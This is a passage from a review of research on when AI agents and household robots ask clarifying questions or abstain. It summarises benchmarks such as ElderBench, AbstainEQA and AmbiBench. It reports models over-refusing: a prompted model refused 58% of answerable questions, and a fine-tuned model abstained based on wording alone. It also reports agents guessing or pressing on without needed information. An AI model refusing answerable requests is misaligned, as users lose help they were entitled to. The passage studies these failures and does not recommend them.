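However, KnowNo counts options and doesn't account for the harm a wrong choice could do. Its best-known example is "place the bowl in the microwave", with a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. Suppose the cut-off is 15%. If the model gives 90% to the plastic bowl and 10% to the metal one, the robot heats the plastic bowl without asking, which is reasonable. If the probabilities are reversed, it heats the metal bowl without asking and may start a fire. A designer could demand a higher success rate to prevent this, but the robot would then also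 ask more often about mugs.

An option can also stay in the set because the model is bad at the task, even when the instruction is clear. The person then has to answer a question that a better model wouldn't need to ask. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) lists later work that separates ambiguity from difficulty, and work that revises a plan by checking the assumptions behind it.

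Tasks with many steps raise a further problem, because what the robot does at one step affects what it sees at the next. KnowNo handles this by giving a whole sequence the score of its least certain step. *CoFineLLM* (2025) also calibrates on the least certain step, and it fine-tunes the language model that does the planning. Unlike REVOIR, neither method assigns a penalty to asking a question or making a mistake.

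### How often people are unclear

Whether a system that asks is worth building depends partly on how often people give unclear instructions. For *ElderBench*, Zhan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 28 people aged 59 to 84 about what they would like a phone agent to do, and collected 249 instructions.

| Type of instruction | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out details | 38.15% | – |
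| Indirect | 19.28% | "The sound is too low, I cannot hear it" |
| Clear | 17.67% | – |
| Unclear reference | 12.85% | "Add this number to the blacklist" |
| Hesitation or self-correction | 12.05% | – |

The 12.85% comes to 32 instructions, and it probably overstates how often an agent would need to ask. "This number" is unclear by itself, but the agent doesn't need to ask if the screen shows a single phone number. It should ask if the screen shows a list of recent calls.

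Zhan and colleagues then rewrote 100 of the instructions as short, direct commands and gave two agents both versions. AutoGLM, an agent built to operate phones, completed 37 tasks with the original wording and 61 with the new one. Qwen3-VL-Flash went from 23 to 46. On the 13 tasks with unclear references, AutoGLM improved from 5 to 10 and Qwen3-VL-Flash from 5 to 7.

The agents couldn't ask questions in this test, so the improvement gives only a rough idea of what clarification might achieve. Some of the improvement was unrelated to ambiguity, because rewriting also helped on the 18 instructions that were already clear. On those, AutoGLM's successes rose from 5 to 9 and Qwen3-VL-Flash's from 3 to 7. The researchers also reviewed AutoGLM's 63 failures on tasks in live apps. They attributed 36 to misunderstanding the user or not recognising what the agent could do, including cases where it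 chose a meaning for a vague reference without enough evidence.

### Robots that answer anyway

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, collected 500 questions that 50 people wrote for a household robot after watching videos filmed inside homes. About a third of the questions (32.4%) lacked something the robot would need to answer them. The researchers then built a test called AbstainEQA, with 1,636 questions a robot shouldn't answer and 1,636 it should. The table shows how often six models and a group of people correctly abstained, for each of five reasons to abstain.

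| Reason to abstain | Example | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several things fit | "What is on the white cabinet?", with several in view | 0–11% | 89% |
| The information isn't available | "Who put the vase on the table?" | 3–86% | 99% |
| The robot would have to touch something | What is inside a closed box | 1–61% | 99% |
| False presupposition | What a teddy bear is made of, when there isn't one | 1–40% | 94% |
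| Matter of taste | "Is the painting on the wall beautiful?" | 0–15% | 75% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best overall abstention rate, 42.8%, compared with 91.2% for people. But it abstained on 4.4% of the questions where several things fit, as in the three mugs example. Qwen2.5-VL-7B did best on those, at 10.6%. The gap between models and people is largest on these questions. The scoring was based on abstention, however, so a model that described what was on every white cabinet could have failed despite giving a useful answer.

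An unclear question can also waste a robot's time. In another experiment, a robot explored a simulated home to find the answer. When it should have declined the question, it examined 43% more camera frames on average and reached the target 61% of the time, down from 77%. Asking "which pillow?" before setting off would avoid the extra search. The lower success rate is harder to interpret because the unclear questions kept the same targets as the clear ones, so a robot that went to a different pillow that fitted the description would have counted as a failure.

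Telling the model when to abstain made it abstain too often. With one such prompt, Qwen2.5-VL-7B abstained on 76% of the questions where it should have, up from 29%. The published precision figures imply that it also refused 58% of the answerable questions, up from 9%. If a third of questions need abstention, as in the survey, the model would choose correctly between answering and abstaining about 53% of the time, down from about 71%.

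Fine-tuning raised correct abstentions much further, to 83%, but the rate was still 83% when Wu and colleagues gave the model random pictures, so the model had learned which wordings usually call for abstention. That doesn't help with "the red mug", where the wording stays the same and only the number of mugs changes.

### Phone agents that can't ask, or don't

*AmbiBench* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested phone agents on 240 tasks in 25 apps, with instructions at four levels of clarity. GPT-5 simulated the user and answered suitable questions based on what the user wanted.

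| Level | Instruction for the same meal | What the agent has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed | Lists every step, from opening the app to paying | Nothing |
| Standard | Names the meal, a medium Coke Zero and no ice | The steps |
| Incomplete | "Order a Filet-O-Fish Meal in the McDonald's app" | The steps, the drink and the ice |
| Ambiguous | "Order a hamburger meal" | All of these, and which meal |

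AutoGLM and MobileAgentV2, which couldn't ask the user questions, completed none of the Ambiguous tasks, though AutoGLM completed 65.2% of the Detailed ones. Fairy, an agent that can ask, was worse than AutoGLM at following detailed instructions but completed 26.2% of the Incomplete tasks. Sun and colleagues conclude that the ability to ask can outweigh weaker execution.

The researchers designed the test to make guessing fail, though. Whenever an instruction left out a detail, the user wanted something other than the app's default, such as a Coke Zero when the app would add an ordinary Coke. This prevents an agent from succeeding by luck, but it also removes the situations in which guessing makes sense. Many people who don't mention a drink would presumably be happy with the default.

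Sun and colleagues reran the Incomplete tasks that Fairy had completed, with its questions switched off, and it completed none of them. Fairy had therefore obtained the missing details by asking. But the default was wrong in every one of these tasks, so the result doesn't show that a phone agent should always ask. A test that drew the missing details from real orders would better show how often a question is worthwhile.

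The option to ask also did little to help agents that didn't use it. The table shows averages over the whole test for some of the agents.

| Agent | Could it ask? | Tasks completed | Missing details obtained by asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairy, with Gemini 3 Flash | Yes | 40.4% | 17.7% |
| AutoGLM | No | 35.4% | – |
| UI-TARS-7B | Yes | 21.7% | 12.0% |
| MobileAgentV2 | No | 20.4% | – |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Yes | 10.0% | 2.4% |

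Even Fairy obtained less than a fifth of the missing details. Qwen3-VL-8B hardly asked at all and pressed on without the information it needed.

### The case against frequent questions

An agent that asks more questions will also ask more bad ones. Fairy, which learned the most from its users, also broke *AmbiBench*'s rules for good questions more often than UI-TARS or Qwen3-VL-8B did. Under those rules, an agent shouldn't ask about something the user has already said, details the user doesn't care about, or trivial steps such as whether to press "confirm". It also shouldn't ask "Which one would you like?" without giving the options. A robot following these rules would ask "The one by the kettle or the one by the sink?" instead of "Which mug?"

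Riedler and colleagues argue that a model shouldn't ask for clarification or list several answers when it is clear what the user means. They draw on the philosopher H. P. Grice, who argued in 1975 that people expect each other to cooperate in conversation. Under his *maxim of quantity*, speakers should give as much information as the exchange requires and no more.

Grice's maxim explains what is wrong with a needless list better than what is wrong with a needless question. If there is only one red mug and the robot asks which one the person wants, it has given too little rather than too much. The maxim also counts against a bare guess, because "the bus is red" leaves out something the listener needs if the picture shows three buses. The maxim therefore supports matching the reply to the situation, and it would support a question about the three mugs.

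REVOIR's results on household tasks suggest that many questions are unnecessary. In these tasks, an agent cooks a meal for a simulated user with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied about as many preferences as an agent that always asked, with one eleventh of the questions. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also gave it examples of other users' preferences, it did about 6 percentage points better than the agent that always asked. It could then guess many preferences well and ask only about the rest.

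The opposite fault, asking too rarely, was more common among ordinary models in the question-answering test. With a standard prompt that let it either ask or answer, GPT-5.4-mini rarely asked for clarification once its reasoning effort was set above "low". It seems to have used the extra reasoning to improve its answer to one reading of the question.

The simulated users in this study and in *AmbiBench* were language models, which don't get annoyed. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared their simulated user with human annotators, who agreed with it on 72 of 89 decisions about whether to accept an answer. That supports the simulation's judgment of answers but doesn't measure how much questions burden people. Researchers could estimate this burden by having people live with a robot that asks often and one that asks rarely, and recording how often they ignore each robot's questions, answer carelessly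 or fetch the mug themselves.
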